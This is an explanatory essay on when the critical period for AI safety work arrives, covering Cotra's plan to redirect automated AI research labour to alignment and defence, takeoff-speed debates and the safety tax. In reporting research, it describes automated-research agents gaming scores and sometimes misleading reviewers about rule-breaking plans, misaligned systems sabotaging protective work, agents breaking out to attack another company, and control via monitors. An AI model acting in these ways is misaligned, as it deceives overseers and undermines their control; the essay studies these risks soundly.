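# Crunch time in AI: whether the critical period for safety work comes suddenly or gradually, and how to prepare for it

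## What people mean by crunch time

People who work on AI safety and governance use "crunch time" informally for a period that contains an unusually large share of the decisions that will shape the outcome of advanced AI, and in which people can still influence those decisions. In ordinary English the phrase means the last stretch before a deadline, and its meaning in AI is also somewhat loose. Writers on AI have used it for this whole century, for the last few months before a dangerous system exists, and for a phase of AI development with a fairly specific technical trigger. So two people who disagree about whether crunch time is near may only be using the term differently.

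Often the disagreement is real, though, and it has practical consequences, because laws, research programmes and careers all take time to have an effect. Someone who expects a short decisive period ten years from now has good reason to spend the next few years on training and contacts, but someone who thinks the period has already started would miss it by doing the same. If no such period is coming, money and effort held back for it go to waste.

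### Decisions spread over time

Rose Hadshar's short forum post *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023) gives the most useful picture of the idea. She asks the reader to imagine every decision that affects how transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, turns out. These decisions vary in importance, which is the size of their effect on the outcome, and in how easy they are to influence. Nobody can influence past decisions, and some future ones may be just as fixed, though it is hard to tell which. How easy the rest are to influence depends a lot on who is trying, including what resources they have, whom they know, and how many steps separate them from the US president.

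One of these decisions was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Others attract less notice, as when an engineer picks the reward function (the rule that scores a model's behaviour in training), a company keeps a new capability to itself, a legislature passes a rule, or a manager finds a system behaving badly and either shuts it down or leaves it running.

Suppose a decision will change the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points, and a particular civil servant has a one in a hundred chance of tipping it the right way. The civil servant can then expect to improve the chance of a good outcome by a tenth of a percentage point. Ten such decisions add up to about one point whether they all fall in a single year or arrive once a year for a decade, but only the first case is a crunch time.

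Important decisions won't necessarily cluster in one period, and Hadshar lists several other ways they could be distributed over time. The most important ones may already have been made. Decisions may gradually matter less as humanity loses control of its affairs. There may be several peaks with quiet stretches between them, or a sudden end, where an AI takeover leaves no decisions for humans to make. She adds that predictability matters too, since it is hard to influence something nobody saw coming.

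### Takeoff, automation and the intelligence explosion

People who expect decisions to bunch together usually argue that AI progress itself may speed up sharply. Three terms recur in their explanations.

Automation of AI research means that AI systems do most or all of the work of building better AI systems, which includes more than writing code. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra emphasised management, approval and review in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026. She said that progress can only go so fast as long as humans have to do those tasks. Cotra was then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and has since moved to METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

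An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating progress that comes from AI systems doing research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. The growth rate itself rises, say from 2% a year to 4% and then 8%, whereas in steady exponential growth it stays fixed. Cotra says the progress one would have expected over the next ten, twenty or thirty years might arrive in a year or two, or even in six months.

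The loop can also close only partway, with AI improving its own software while people still run the chip factories. Closing it fully would mean automating those factories, the machines that make their equipment, and so on down to raw materials. Cotra credits this distinction to Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought.

Takeoff is the passage from AI at roughly human level to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human at essentially all intellectual work. People disagree about where to draw the line between fast and slow takeoffs. In Cotra's picture of a fast takeoff, it takes twelve months to get from the automation of AI research to vastly superhuman AI. Some people expect takeoff to take days or weeks.

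These three things need not happen together. Laboratories could automate their research, but a shortage of chips or slow experiments could still keep progress from exploding. If takeoff is fast, though, people would have to make many decisions in a short time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the world would have to handle large challenges far faster than its institutions can manage, with little room for long deliberation or trial and error.

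### How the usage varies

Hadshar uses the term in its broadest sense, to mean the peak of important decisions that people can influence. The narrower senses are best read as guesses about where that peak would fall or how to recognise it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that AI could destroy humanity, was an early user of the term and applied it most broadly. He said that the human species was already in crunch time, and compared the present to the hour before a final exam. In 2021 the narrower phrase "final crunch time" appeared, meaning the last few months to few years before the critical systems arrive. On that view, most of the alignment work, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend, would happen in this period. As people repeated the phrase, they dropped the word "final", and it became hard to tell whether "crunch time" meant the last few months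 or the century.

In a related usage, current by 2023, crunch time is a period shortly before critical systems exist when an hour of alignment research achieves much more than it does earlier. Such a period is plausible because researchers would have something close to the dangerous system to study, instead of guessing from weaker ones, and capable AI models could help with the work.

One objection to this is that delegating to assistants who may be incompetent or ill-intentioned requires the same expertise one hoped to get from them, so the hardest parts of alignment would not get easier. Another is that the next generation of models might already be the critical one. A person who holds both views will deny that a productive period is coming but insist that the decisive time is now, which is confusing when one person uses "crunch time" for the productive period and the other uses it for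 the decisive one.

Cotra uses the term for the period after AI automates AI research, when superintelligence may soon follow and AI labour is plentiful enough to use for protective tasks. This sense has the most definite trigger of all, but she also told 80,000 Hours that crunch time "isn't 100% a special thing" and that nobody should wait for it before acting.

The last sense defines crunch time by what a person should be doing. Capacity building is work that is valuable because it makes later work better, such as building up training, savings, reputation, contacts, tools or organisations. Direct work aims to change the outcome itself, for example through a safety technique, a law or a decision inside a company. Hadshar cites a definition of crunch time as the period when direct effects become relatively more important than "P2B". The term comes from *P₂B*, an essay on planning, and stands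 for "Plan to P₂B Better", a deliberately circular name for improving one's ability to plan before acting. A planner with a poor model of the world, or too few options, can plan to fix those first.

This crossover can occur without a peak. If decisions were spread evenly over the next decade, a researcher who planned to leave the field in three years would have only one year to use what she learned in a two-year course. She would probably do better to start direct work now, even though nothing about AI had changed.

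The technical trigger and the peak of decisions can also happen at different times. Governments might settle who controls the most powerful systems two years before any laboratory automates its research, and the peak would then be over by the time Cotra's period began.

### Capability, importance and leverage

Much of the confusion comes from treating three quantities that change over time as one. Capability is what AI systems can do at a given time. Decision importance is how much is at stake in the choices people make at that time. Leverage is how much a given amount of effort changes the outcome. Forecasts of AI "timelines" are nearly always about capability, and people tend to infer the other two from them.

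A hypothetical case shows why that fails. Suppose AI capability rises by a steady ten points a year on some index, and a ministry official has a 1% chance of changing a planned licensing law in an ordinary month. For the two months when the drafting committee sits, her chance is 20% a month. Her leverage has grown twentyfold while capability has risen by less than two points. A month after the committee finishes, a laboratory finds a training method that raises the index by fifteen points overnight, but her chance of changing the law is back at 1% or lower.

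*Timelines to what?*, an essay on the Coefficient Giving Substack, puts numbers on the same distinction. Its author largely defers to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose views on capability imply roughly a 25% chance of full automation of AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. Greenblatt's distribution of decision importance over time is noticeably later. The author then multiplies each period's importance by a guess at its leverage and rescales the results to total 100%.

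| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The curves' midpoints differ by up to nearly five years. The even-odds date for capability is March 2031. If importance is spread evenly within each period, half of it falls before about the end of 2034. Accounting for leverage moves the midpoint back to early 2030. The same person, with one set of beliefs about AI, therefore gets three different answers to "when does it matter?"

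The early multiplier is high because fewer people will be working on the problem if powerful AI comes soon, and because they can target their work better when they can already name the likely companies, techniques and political leaders. These are decent reasons, but the figures are uncertain. The author says that they may be totally wrong and that they come from crudely repurposing answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey. The result also depends heavily on them. With multipliers of 2 and 1/2 instead of 3 and 1/3, the share before 2029 drops from 44% to about 32%.

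Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions the direction of the adjustment as well as its size. It defines leverage as a strategy's expected impact if a particular timeline turns out to be correct, and keeps that separate from how probable the timeline is. A scenario can deserve a lot of effort because it is likely or because effort would be unusually effective in it, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

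### What the word is good for, and where it misleads

Hadshar thinks the term "crunch time" can still be useful if a peak is likely enough. It can signal that it's time to switch from improving one's position to using it. It also summarizes a lot of evidence in two words, for example that fifteen particular things have happened, so fifty others will probably follow soon. And it can help many people act at once, which in some scenarios would matter more than anything a single person did.

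All of that depends on people knowing whether crunch time has begun. Hadshar contrasts a world in which a person's probability that it has begun jumps from 5% to 65% with one in which that probability hovers at 48% indefinitely. In the second, the peak may be real but still useless as a signal. Knowledge may also be uneven. A crunch time that one laboratory knows about is quite different from one that 5% of the educated public has noticed, and both differ from one that most of the world recognises.

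Length is an even bigger problem, because a crunch time of one day has very little in common with one of five years. In a day, people can use only what they already have, such as a written plan or a contact who will answer the phone. Five years is long enough to train people and found organisations, but too long for people to go without sleep or savings. Anna Salamon made a similar point about calling AI risk an "emergency" in an essay carried by the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022). She argued that what a person should change in an emergency depends first of all on its timescale. The number of actors also matters, since preparing for one choice by one company is different from preparing for thousands of choices by thousands of people.

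Crunch time may also come at different times for different people. Anton Leicht's essay *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* places the greatest danger for policy in the transition from AI that does human-level economic work at scale to AI with superhuman planning and research abilities. A laboratory researcher whose safety technique has to be ready before that transition begins would face crunch time earlier than a government official would. Hadshar doubts that the distributions differ wildly between individuals, but thinks they might differ noticeably between government and the laboratories. She suggests that people could speak of crunch time for a particular field, which seems right and would prevent some arguments.

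Views on whether and how crunch time will come fall into roughly four groups. Cotra expects a short, recognisable period that begins when AI automates AI research. Others expect the pressure to rise gradually and in bursts, with no single starting point. A more pessimistic group thinks superintelligence will arrive too suddenly for anyone to use the time just before it. Many economists and sceptics expect AI to spread at about the pace of earlier technologies, with no crunch time soon.

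## The view that a short, recognisable period begins when AI automates AI research

Ajeya Cotra's plan for crunch time is to wait until AI systems have taken over AI research, then move as many of them as possible from that research to work that protects against the more powerful systems to come. The plan sounds circular because it relies on a dangerous technology to make itself safe, and Cotra told 80,000 Hours that many people who worry about AI dismiss it. She is fairly optimistic about it, though she would much rather the world went more slowly, and she doubts that AI companies will do their part.

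### From automated research to protective work

The process starts inside the AI companies, as their systems take over more and more of the research. Cotra expects AI to outperform the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely on a computer, probably in the early 2030s. She may now expect this sooner. In March 2026 she wrote in a post that she had underestimated AI capabilities again, and according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, forecasts she made that January were already starting to come true.

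Once AI automates AI research, a decade or more of progress may fit into the year or so before superintelligence. The systems may not be very dangerous at first. They can do an enormous amount of research, and people can still control them for some months.

During those months she would put AI labour into four kinds of work. Alignment comes first because if the systems are not honestly trying to do what people ask, their other work is suspect too. Each generation of systems would help to align and control the next. In cyber defence, they would find and patch security holes in power grids or weapons before an attacker found them. In biodefence, they would help to detect new pathogens, develop treatments and scale up the manufacture of protective equipment. The last category, collective decision-making, is vaguer, and includes finding policies that large numbers of people can accept and working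 out what sort of agreement would suit both the United States and China.

Cotra thinks it's easy to imagine the harm from a new technology in detail and forget the responses that the same technology allows. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, but they also let the police chase the gunmen, and people use computers to defend other computers against hackers. She admits that the comparison is limited, since the police didn't have to adopt cars within twelve months.

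The leading company would also have a selfish reason not to cooperate, since moving its AI labour to protective work by itself could let a competitor overtake it. Cotra hopes that a clear warning that superintelligence was six, twelve or eighteen months away would make coordination possible.

### Why she singles out this period

The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested to Cotra that people should presumably use AI for biodefence as soon as it can help, whether or not an intelligence explosion is under way. Cotra partly agreed, but gave two reasons for concentrating on the explosion.

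One difference from ordinary times is that people would have to choose work that produces results quickly. A two-year project that would otherwise be excellent would finish too late to help if superintelligence arrived after one year.

Her other reason is that people could use AI systems to fill gaps in AI's own skills. A system might be superb at programming but poor at moral philosophy or vaccine logistics. Systems in this period are by definition good at AI research, so they could help people fine-tune a model for biodefence by training it further on specialised material, or build software around it that supplies tools and splits up its tasks. Today that might take a large team and produce a mediocre tool. With plentiful automated researchers, it could become easy enough to be worth doing.

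This second reason makes the period more than the next step in AI progress, but it applies more strongly to some skills than to others. Fast research helps if a model lacks a skill because nobody has found the right training method. It helps less if the training data doesn't exist. For example, if there are no good records of how people run a vaccine factory, someone has to collect them, and that takes time however clever the researchers are.

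### The claim that most alignment work comes last

The idea of a "final crunch time", which Eli Tyre reported in 2021, also puts most alignment work near the end. The argument is that researchers will only then have the relevant systems to study, whether or not AI has automated research. Someone trying in 2015 to stop chatbots from flattering their users would have had no comparable chatbot to test a method on, and much of their work would have been guesswork about how such systems would turn out.

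People who work on alignment theory object that the hard part is conceptual. It includes questions such as what it means for a system to have a goal, or what kind of goal stays safe when something very powerful pursues it. Researchers can study those questions without the final system, and they can't easily rush the answers, because each idea builds on the one before. Cotra accepts something close to this. She says that if 100 AI systems work in parallel on a deep theoretical problem, one finds the first step and then they all start looking for the next, with perhaps three or four still to go.

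A defender of the claim can grant most of that. Even if the theory has to come first, somebody must turn it into training methods for particular systems and check that they work, and nobody can do that before the systems exist. The two sides then disagree mainly about how much of the work is theory and how much is this later work. But if the theory takes ten years of steps that must be done in order, leaving it to the last year would be a disaster. The claim is therefore a better argument for being ready at the end than for waiting until then to start.

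### What has to go right

Cotra's plan assumes that the period will last at least about six months even if nobody slows it down, that people will notice it coming, that AI systems will gain useful skills before dangerous ones, and that people will be able to rely on the systems' work.

She says the plan fails if AI crosses some threshold of generality and becomes superintelligent within days or weeks. Even six months might not be enough for a large organisation. If a company spent two months debating whether the moment had come and another month assigning staff and chips, it would have three months left for the work. There are also limits to how much AI can speed up factories and diplomacy. A US–China agreement, for example, would probably still require people from both countries to meet and approve it.

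Outsiders might not notice when this period begins, because a company could keep its progress secret. Cotra wants companies to publish regular figures on how much of their research is done and reviewed by AI.

She also describes several orders in which AI systems could gain skills, each of which would ruin the plan. In the most extreme, the systems are brilliant at AI research but bad at everything else, even safety research. Perhaps all they can do is help future models learn more from less data. Everyone might know for six months that an intelligence explosion was under way and still have no systems fit for protective work. Wiblin replies that such a narrow system would not be much of a threat on its own. Cotra answers that it might find, almost by blind search, a training method that suddenly produced a general superintelligence. There would then be no useful period, because AI systems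 would go straight from being too narrow to help to being too powerful to control.

A milder form of this seems much more likely. Companies work hardest on coding and AI research, and models learn these skills quickly because it is easy to check whether a program runs. Cotra has noticed that AI is much better at helping her friends in machine learning than at helping her make grant decisions. Luckily, a lot of safety research is very similar to ordinary machine-learning research, so AI would probably help with alignment early, and with policy design and negotiation only later.

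Dangerous skills could also come before the matching defences. Wiblin's example was a specialised model that can design worse viruses, arriving before any model can work out good countermeasures, which requires broad knowledge of biology, medicine and social science. AI might also be good at ideas but bad at carrying them out. It could design a protective device and recommend making ten billion of them, but be no use in running the factories. Cotra therefore thinks some people should specialise now in whatever AI is likely to be worst at later, such as stockpiling protective equipment.

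### Whether people can trust the work

Cotra thinks a misaligned system would be unsafe to use for some other work as well as for alignment research. A system that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have a reason to do biodefence badly. It would also have a reason not to help people think more clearly, since they might then work out that it was misaligned.

If the people in charge check everything the systems produce, they slow the work to human speed, and if they don't, they may give the systems a chance to take over. Cotra has a good deal of hope for "control" techniques, which aim to get useful work out of a system even if it is working against its users, for instance by having other models monitor it. She is reasonably confident that they will work on early systems, which would be well short of superintelligence.

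Automated alignment research could also go wrong when the AI systems doing it are honest. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that the research could look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody has spotted, so that developers build the next system in the false belief that it is safe. They set aside sabotage and cases where researchers know they have not found a solution. Much of alignment research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no simple test for telling a good answer from a bad one.

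UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists four reasons from the paper why this might be worse with AI than with human researchers. Training pushes a system towards whatever reviewers accept, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. AI mistakes may not look like human ones, and some AI arguments may be too hard for people to assess. AI systems also tend to share training data and internal parameters, so their errors are likely to coincide. Shared errors matter a lot if AI systems are meant to check each other. Five reviewers who each miss one error in five would together miss only about one in 3,000 if their mistakes were independent, but one in five if they were copies of one model that all miss the same errors.

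As a partial solution, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using automated researchers heavily on empirical work, including experiments on how to evaluate AI output and detect scheming. People could then use the improved methods to judge the work that is harder to check. This seems sensible, but the experiments would use up time at the start of a period that may last only a year.

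### Early evidence from automated alignment research

Researchers have begun to test the idea on current systems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed with a broader experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

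They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and complying with "jailbreak" prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. A monitor rejected any method that copied behaviour from a stronger model or used the test data.

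The score came from three to five public benchmarks per behaviour. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score the method closed:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any of them fails to improve, so an agent couldn't win by doing well on one test and ignoring another. If an agent closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, an ordinary average would be 0.6, but the geometric mean would be 0. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

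The agents made progress on all ten behaviours, closing 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The size of the agents' lead also depends heavily on which human proposals they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20%, but it also puts Claude's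 best method only 20% ahead of the best human one. That human idea must therefore have closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

The part of the study closest to Cotra's plan used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on the same automated audit used to measure this result, and the audit covered only the ten chosen behaviours.

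Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Mostly the agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the winning methods involved cheating. The cheating was easy for monitors to detect because the agents tended to write their intentions in their reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models might not.

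This is encouraging but limited evidence for Cotra's argument. It shows AI doing useful alignment work for about $4 an hour when people have already defined the problem and built a test for it. The danger Bowkis and colleagues describe is in work with no such test, and Chen and colleagues chose their problems partly to avoid it. They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each experiment takes five days, a single line of research can complete only about 70 a year, whereas the agents here tried twice as many in two days. Running many lines at once would help, except where each experiment depends on the last.

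### Whether companies would move the labour

Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies won't put enough effort into it, not because of misalignment. Suppose a company has AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people. It might assign only 100 of them to safety, which could still be more safety researchers than it had ever employed, while the other 99,900 made AI more powerful. Competitors would be close behind, and customers would be paying for other things. Large companies are also bad at changing direction suddenly, so she would like them to steadily raise the share of AI labour going to safety as the systems improve.

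The three leading companies have all discussed using AI for safety work, Anthropic most explicitly. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asked whether the company's models could help to align themselves. Anthropic has since said that it might want Claude to align stronger successors directly once Claude is better at alignment research than the best humans. In 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a programme at OpenAI to automate alignment research. Cotra says Google DeepMind has the same general plan, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) records no explicit strategy from that company for ensuring that it could control or align human-level AI.

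OpenAI has come closest to naming a fraction. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated a July 2023 pledge to give safety at least 20% of the company's computing resources. Leike had by then left and said that OpenAI was not keeping the pledge, as The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* notes. Altman's wording, quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*, was "safety efforts across the entire company". That could include a great deal of ordinary product testing, and it doesn't settle what automated researchers would work on in an intelligence explosion.

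When the interview with Cotra came out in February 2026, Wiblin wrote that no company had made a quantitative commitment about the AI labour it would redirect. That still appears to be true of all three in early December. The heads of several AI companies signed a joint commitment at the White House in September. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists four points from it, which cover internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee. None of the four sets a share of labour or computing power for safety.

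Anthropic has at least moved dozens of employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security and related work. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that more than 100 additional technical employees would join them, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This is a real sacrifice for a company in a race. But it reassigns human labour, and Cotra's worry is about what happens when humans are a tiny part of the workforce.

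A law could require AI companies to devote a fixed share of their computing power to safety, or the companies could sign a contract to devote half, so that none of them lost ground. Cotra expects the contract to run into antitrust law. A legal requirement would have to define safety research, which is hard because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Cotra imagines auditors asking team leaders what they are working on, but says regulators lack the technical depth for this. Independent evaluators might help. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei wants the law to put them inside AI companies with "employee-like access".

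### Pausing by degrees

Wiblin asked Cotra why people shouldn't just pause when the explosion starts. She said that her plan was compatible with a pause at that point, and that she hoped for one because twelve months is not enough. But she thinks of pausing as a scale, which runs from putting almost 100% of AI labour into making AI more powerful to putting none into it, a complete stop. Under her plan, people could also use capable AI systems for protective work during a pause.

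This reasoning can sometimes favour developing AI a bit further. A slightly more advanced system might be far better at biodefence and still easy to control, in which case stopping just short of it would be a mistake. Cotra imagines many small pauses and changes of direction along the way.

Cotra would like the passage from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI to take ten or twenty years instead of one. Moving labour along her scale would help, but possibly less than one might expect. If the speed of research were proportional to the AI labour doing it, a twelve-month passage would take two years with half the labour and ten years with a tenth of it. But researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the same chips, so speed probably rises more slowly than labour. If it rises with the square root of labour, halving the labour would lengthen the passage only to about seventeen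 months. Stretching it to ten years would then mean leaving only 1% of AI labour on acceleration, compared with 99.9% in her pessimistic example.

She would also prefer slow progress to a ten-year pause, because restarting could bring a sudden jump. Slow progress would let people study each new level of capability and use it for protection before the next one arrived. It would also partly answer the theorists' objection, since it would allow time for ideas that have to come one after another.

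Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. But the same month, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a Future of Life Institute review that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

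Amodei's position in November was fairly close to Cotra's in principle. Ortutay reports that he argued for a slowdown but described a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". But the steps he announced are much smaller than hers. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. If an intelligence explosion ran through six generations of models in a year, a 14-day wait at each would add twelve weeks.

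A company acting alone probably couldn't add much more than that. Mathur reports Amodei as saying that leading US companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If every American company slowed down together, they could gain at most a year by using up their whole lead over China. The other eight or more years that Cotra wants would require an agreement that included China, and she thinks the idea of such a treaty would take years to become familiar enough for governments to consider.

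## The view that the pressure rises gradually and in bursts

Cotra's plan depends on a trigger that people can recognise. By the summer of 2026, some people working on AI policy had come to distrust that way of thinking. A forecast that AI will automate AI research in, say, 2030 suggests that everything before then will be fairly calm, which they don't expect. They say the world is already in the "midgame" and some of the most important decisions will come before any such date.

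People who hold this view may still expect a short wait. One forecast from that summer put full automation of AI research about four years away, with roughly a 10% chance that it would be possible within one year.

The word "midgame" has changed its meaning a little. Around 2023, it meant the period after AI had become a mainstream interest but before companies thought they were about to build something transformative. Alignment work in the midgame was largely practice for the endgame. By August 2026, that work sounded much less like practice. AI agents had broken out of the company that built them and attacked another, and people were seriously discussing policies that would have been laughed at in April. There might not even be an endgame in which everyone understands the situation and acts carefully, because the outcome could be decided abruptly during the midgame.

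People who talk about the midgame expect a handful of opportunities to account for most of what anyone achieves, whereas in an ordinary career a person might do about the same amount of good every year. They don't think anyone can reliably predict when these opportunities will come. They compare this to March 2020, when years of work on pandemic plans suddenly became important. Some of the people who mattered most then had written such plans, but others had no special preparation and were well placed and quick to react. Other examples are Pearl Harbor, the Cuban Missile Crisis, the financial crisis of September 2008 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

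These examples don't quite support the claim that there is no start date. Hardly anyone could have predicted the dates, but most of these crises were obvious once they had begun. They suggest a series of short crunch times, each with its own start. The Cuban Missile Crisis is a partial exception, because President Kennedy and his advisers discussed it in secret for most of a week before he announced it. A company might likewise make an important decision about AI in a meeting that nobody outside hears about.

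### Smooth and lumpy versions

"Gradual" can mean that each year matters somewhat more than the last, or that there are many peaks with quieter stretches between them. People often conflate these two claims, but they have quite different consequences.

Suppose that over the next ten years, the number of important decisions that people can influence grows by 20% a year. The first year would then have about 4% of the total and the last about 20%. No single month would have as much as 2%, so someone who was ill or distracted for a month would miss little. This steady growth would also be easy to plan for, because people could increase their effort a bit every year.

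Suppose instead that five month-long openings together hold 80% of the total, and that they could come at any time in the decade. Someone who missed one would lose 16% of the total, about ninety times as much as they would lose by missing an ordinary month. Someone who was unavailable for a year would have about a 41% chance of missing at least one. Keeping some time and money free for these openings would be more useful than planning to work slightly harder each year, which wouldn't help much.

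The pressure could also rise both gradually and in bursts, with openings that become larger or more frequent as AI improves. This seems more plausible than either pattern alone. Forethought gives some support for several peaks, since it describes many "forks in the road" and expects some to arrive before anyone has an aligned superintelligence to help. For instance, people would have to draft an agreement to share power after human-level AI arrives without a superintelligence's help.

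A few months of news can't settle whether the pressure rises mostly gradually or mostly in bursts. The events of 2026 look like bursts, with the AI employees' statement in July, the White House commitments in September and Anthropic's delayed training run in November. But events that make the news always look more sudden than the changes behind them. Steady growth in the number of officials who understand AI wouldn't make headlines, though it might be the reason a later proposal succeeded.

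### Why weaker systems might transform the world first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known argument that AI's effects will build up continuously. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of human-level AI first. That version would be nearly as useful, and would bring almost as much economic growth and military power. If he is right, the world will already be changing very quickly by the time superintelligence is within reach.

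To make the claim testable, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 2% a year, roughly the rate in rich countries over the last century, doubling takes 35 years. So even a "slow" takeoff would mean far faster growth than any in economic history. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

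World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so nobody knows yet whether the prediction is right. The steady improvement of AI models since 2018 is some evidence for it, but the dispute is mostly about what happens once AI is much more capable.

Nuclear weapons are the biggest historical exception to Christiano's argument, because a slightly worse atomic bomb may not explode at all. Human intelligence is another possible exception. A chimpanzee's brain is fairly similar to a human's, but chimpanzees do no science. If the last systems before human-level AI were like chimpanzees, they would be of little use, and the final step would be sudden.

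Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill at research, while AI companies try to make every generation of models useful. He responds similarly to the argument from AI self-improvement, saying that a weaker system would also improve itself, but earlier and more slowly.

This is a good reply for skills that companies deliberately train and sell, such as programming. It is less reassuring about skills that appear as a side effect of making models larger, because nobody is trying to make those arrive in small steps.

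Christiano also said that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects later than he does, counting from the present. Christiano was counting back from superintelligence, whose date is in dispute. How much warning people will get depends on what happens before superintelligence, but a person deciding what to do next year also needs an estimate of when the large effects will come.

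The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends describing the shape of the change as "smooth" or "sharp", because people hear "slow" and assume that powerful AI is a long way off.

If takeoff is continuous, people may be able to do more good during it than before it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* even argues that it is worth trading some time now for more time during takeoff. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at about human level.) Cotra values the period just after AI research is automated for a similar reason.

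*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a gradual takeoff is more likely to go well than a sudden one but isn't clearly safer in every respect, because people would have to deal with the most dangerous systems while also dealing with the huge economic and social changes AI had already caused. Weaker systems might show many of the same alignment problems, but companies might train them to hide the symptoms.

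### How much safety work each stage needs

AI capabilities can rise steadily without danger rising steadily too. One way to think about this is through the "safety tax", which is how much developers must invest in safety to keep a system of a given capability acceptably safe. There is a plausible argument that the tax starts fairly low, peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, and then falls.

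The pressure starts low because systems about as clever as people have few ways to threaten humanity's survival. They would struggle to build an independent source of power, or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, since that takes an enormous amount of computing power. They might try to influence an AI company from the inside, but the company could watch for this.

By the time a strongly superintelligent system exists, less capable systems will probably have worked out a lot of the theory and practice of alignment. People may also know much better which ways of building AI are dangerous, which would make it easier to agree to avoid them.

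The middle period is worse because AI may speed up some kinds of research far more than others. Before AI surpasses people, every field moves at roughly human speed, so none can get very far ahead. A strong superintelligence could probably speed up whichever fields people chose. In between, AI might be very good at making AI more capable but still mediocre at making it safe. Improvements in capability are easier to measure, and good safety research may also need philosophical judgement that capability research doesn't.

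The effect could be large. Suppose developers stay safe if they spend one hour on safety research for every four on capability research, or 20% of their time. If AI then made capability research ten times as productive but safety research only twice as productive, they would need to spend about 56% of their time on safety to keep the same balance. If the multipliers were reversed, they would need to spend only about 5%.

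This argument only partly supports the gradual view. It doesn't pick out a day when the danger begins, and the boundaries between the stages are vague. But it implies a peak, so it is inconsistent with the simplest version of that view, in which every year matters more than the last. It also fits quite well with Cotra's plan, because the period in which she wants to use AI for protective work would come just before the safety tax was highest.

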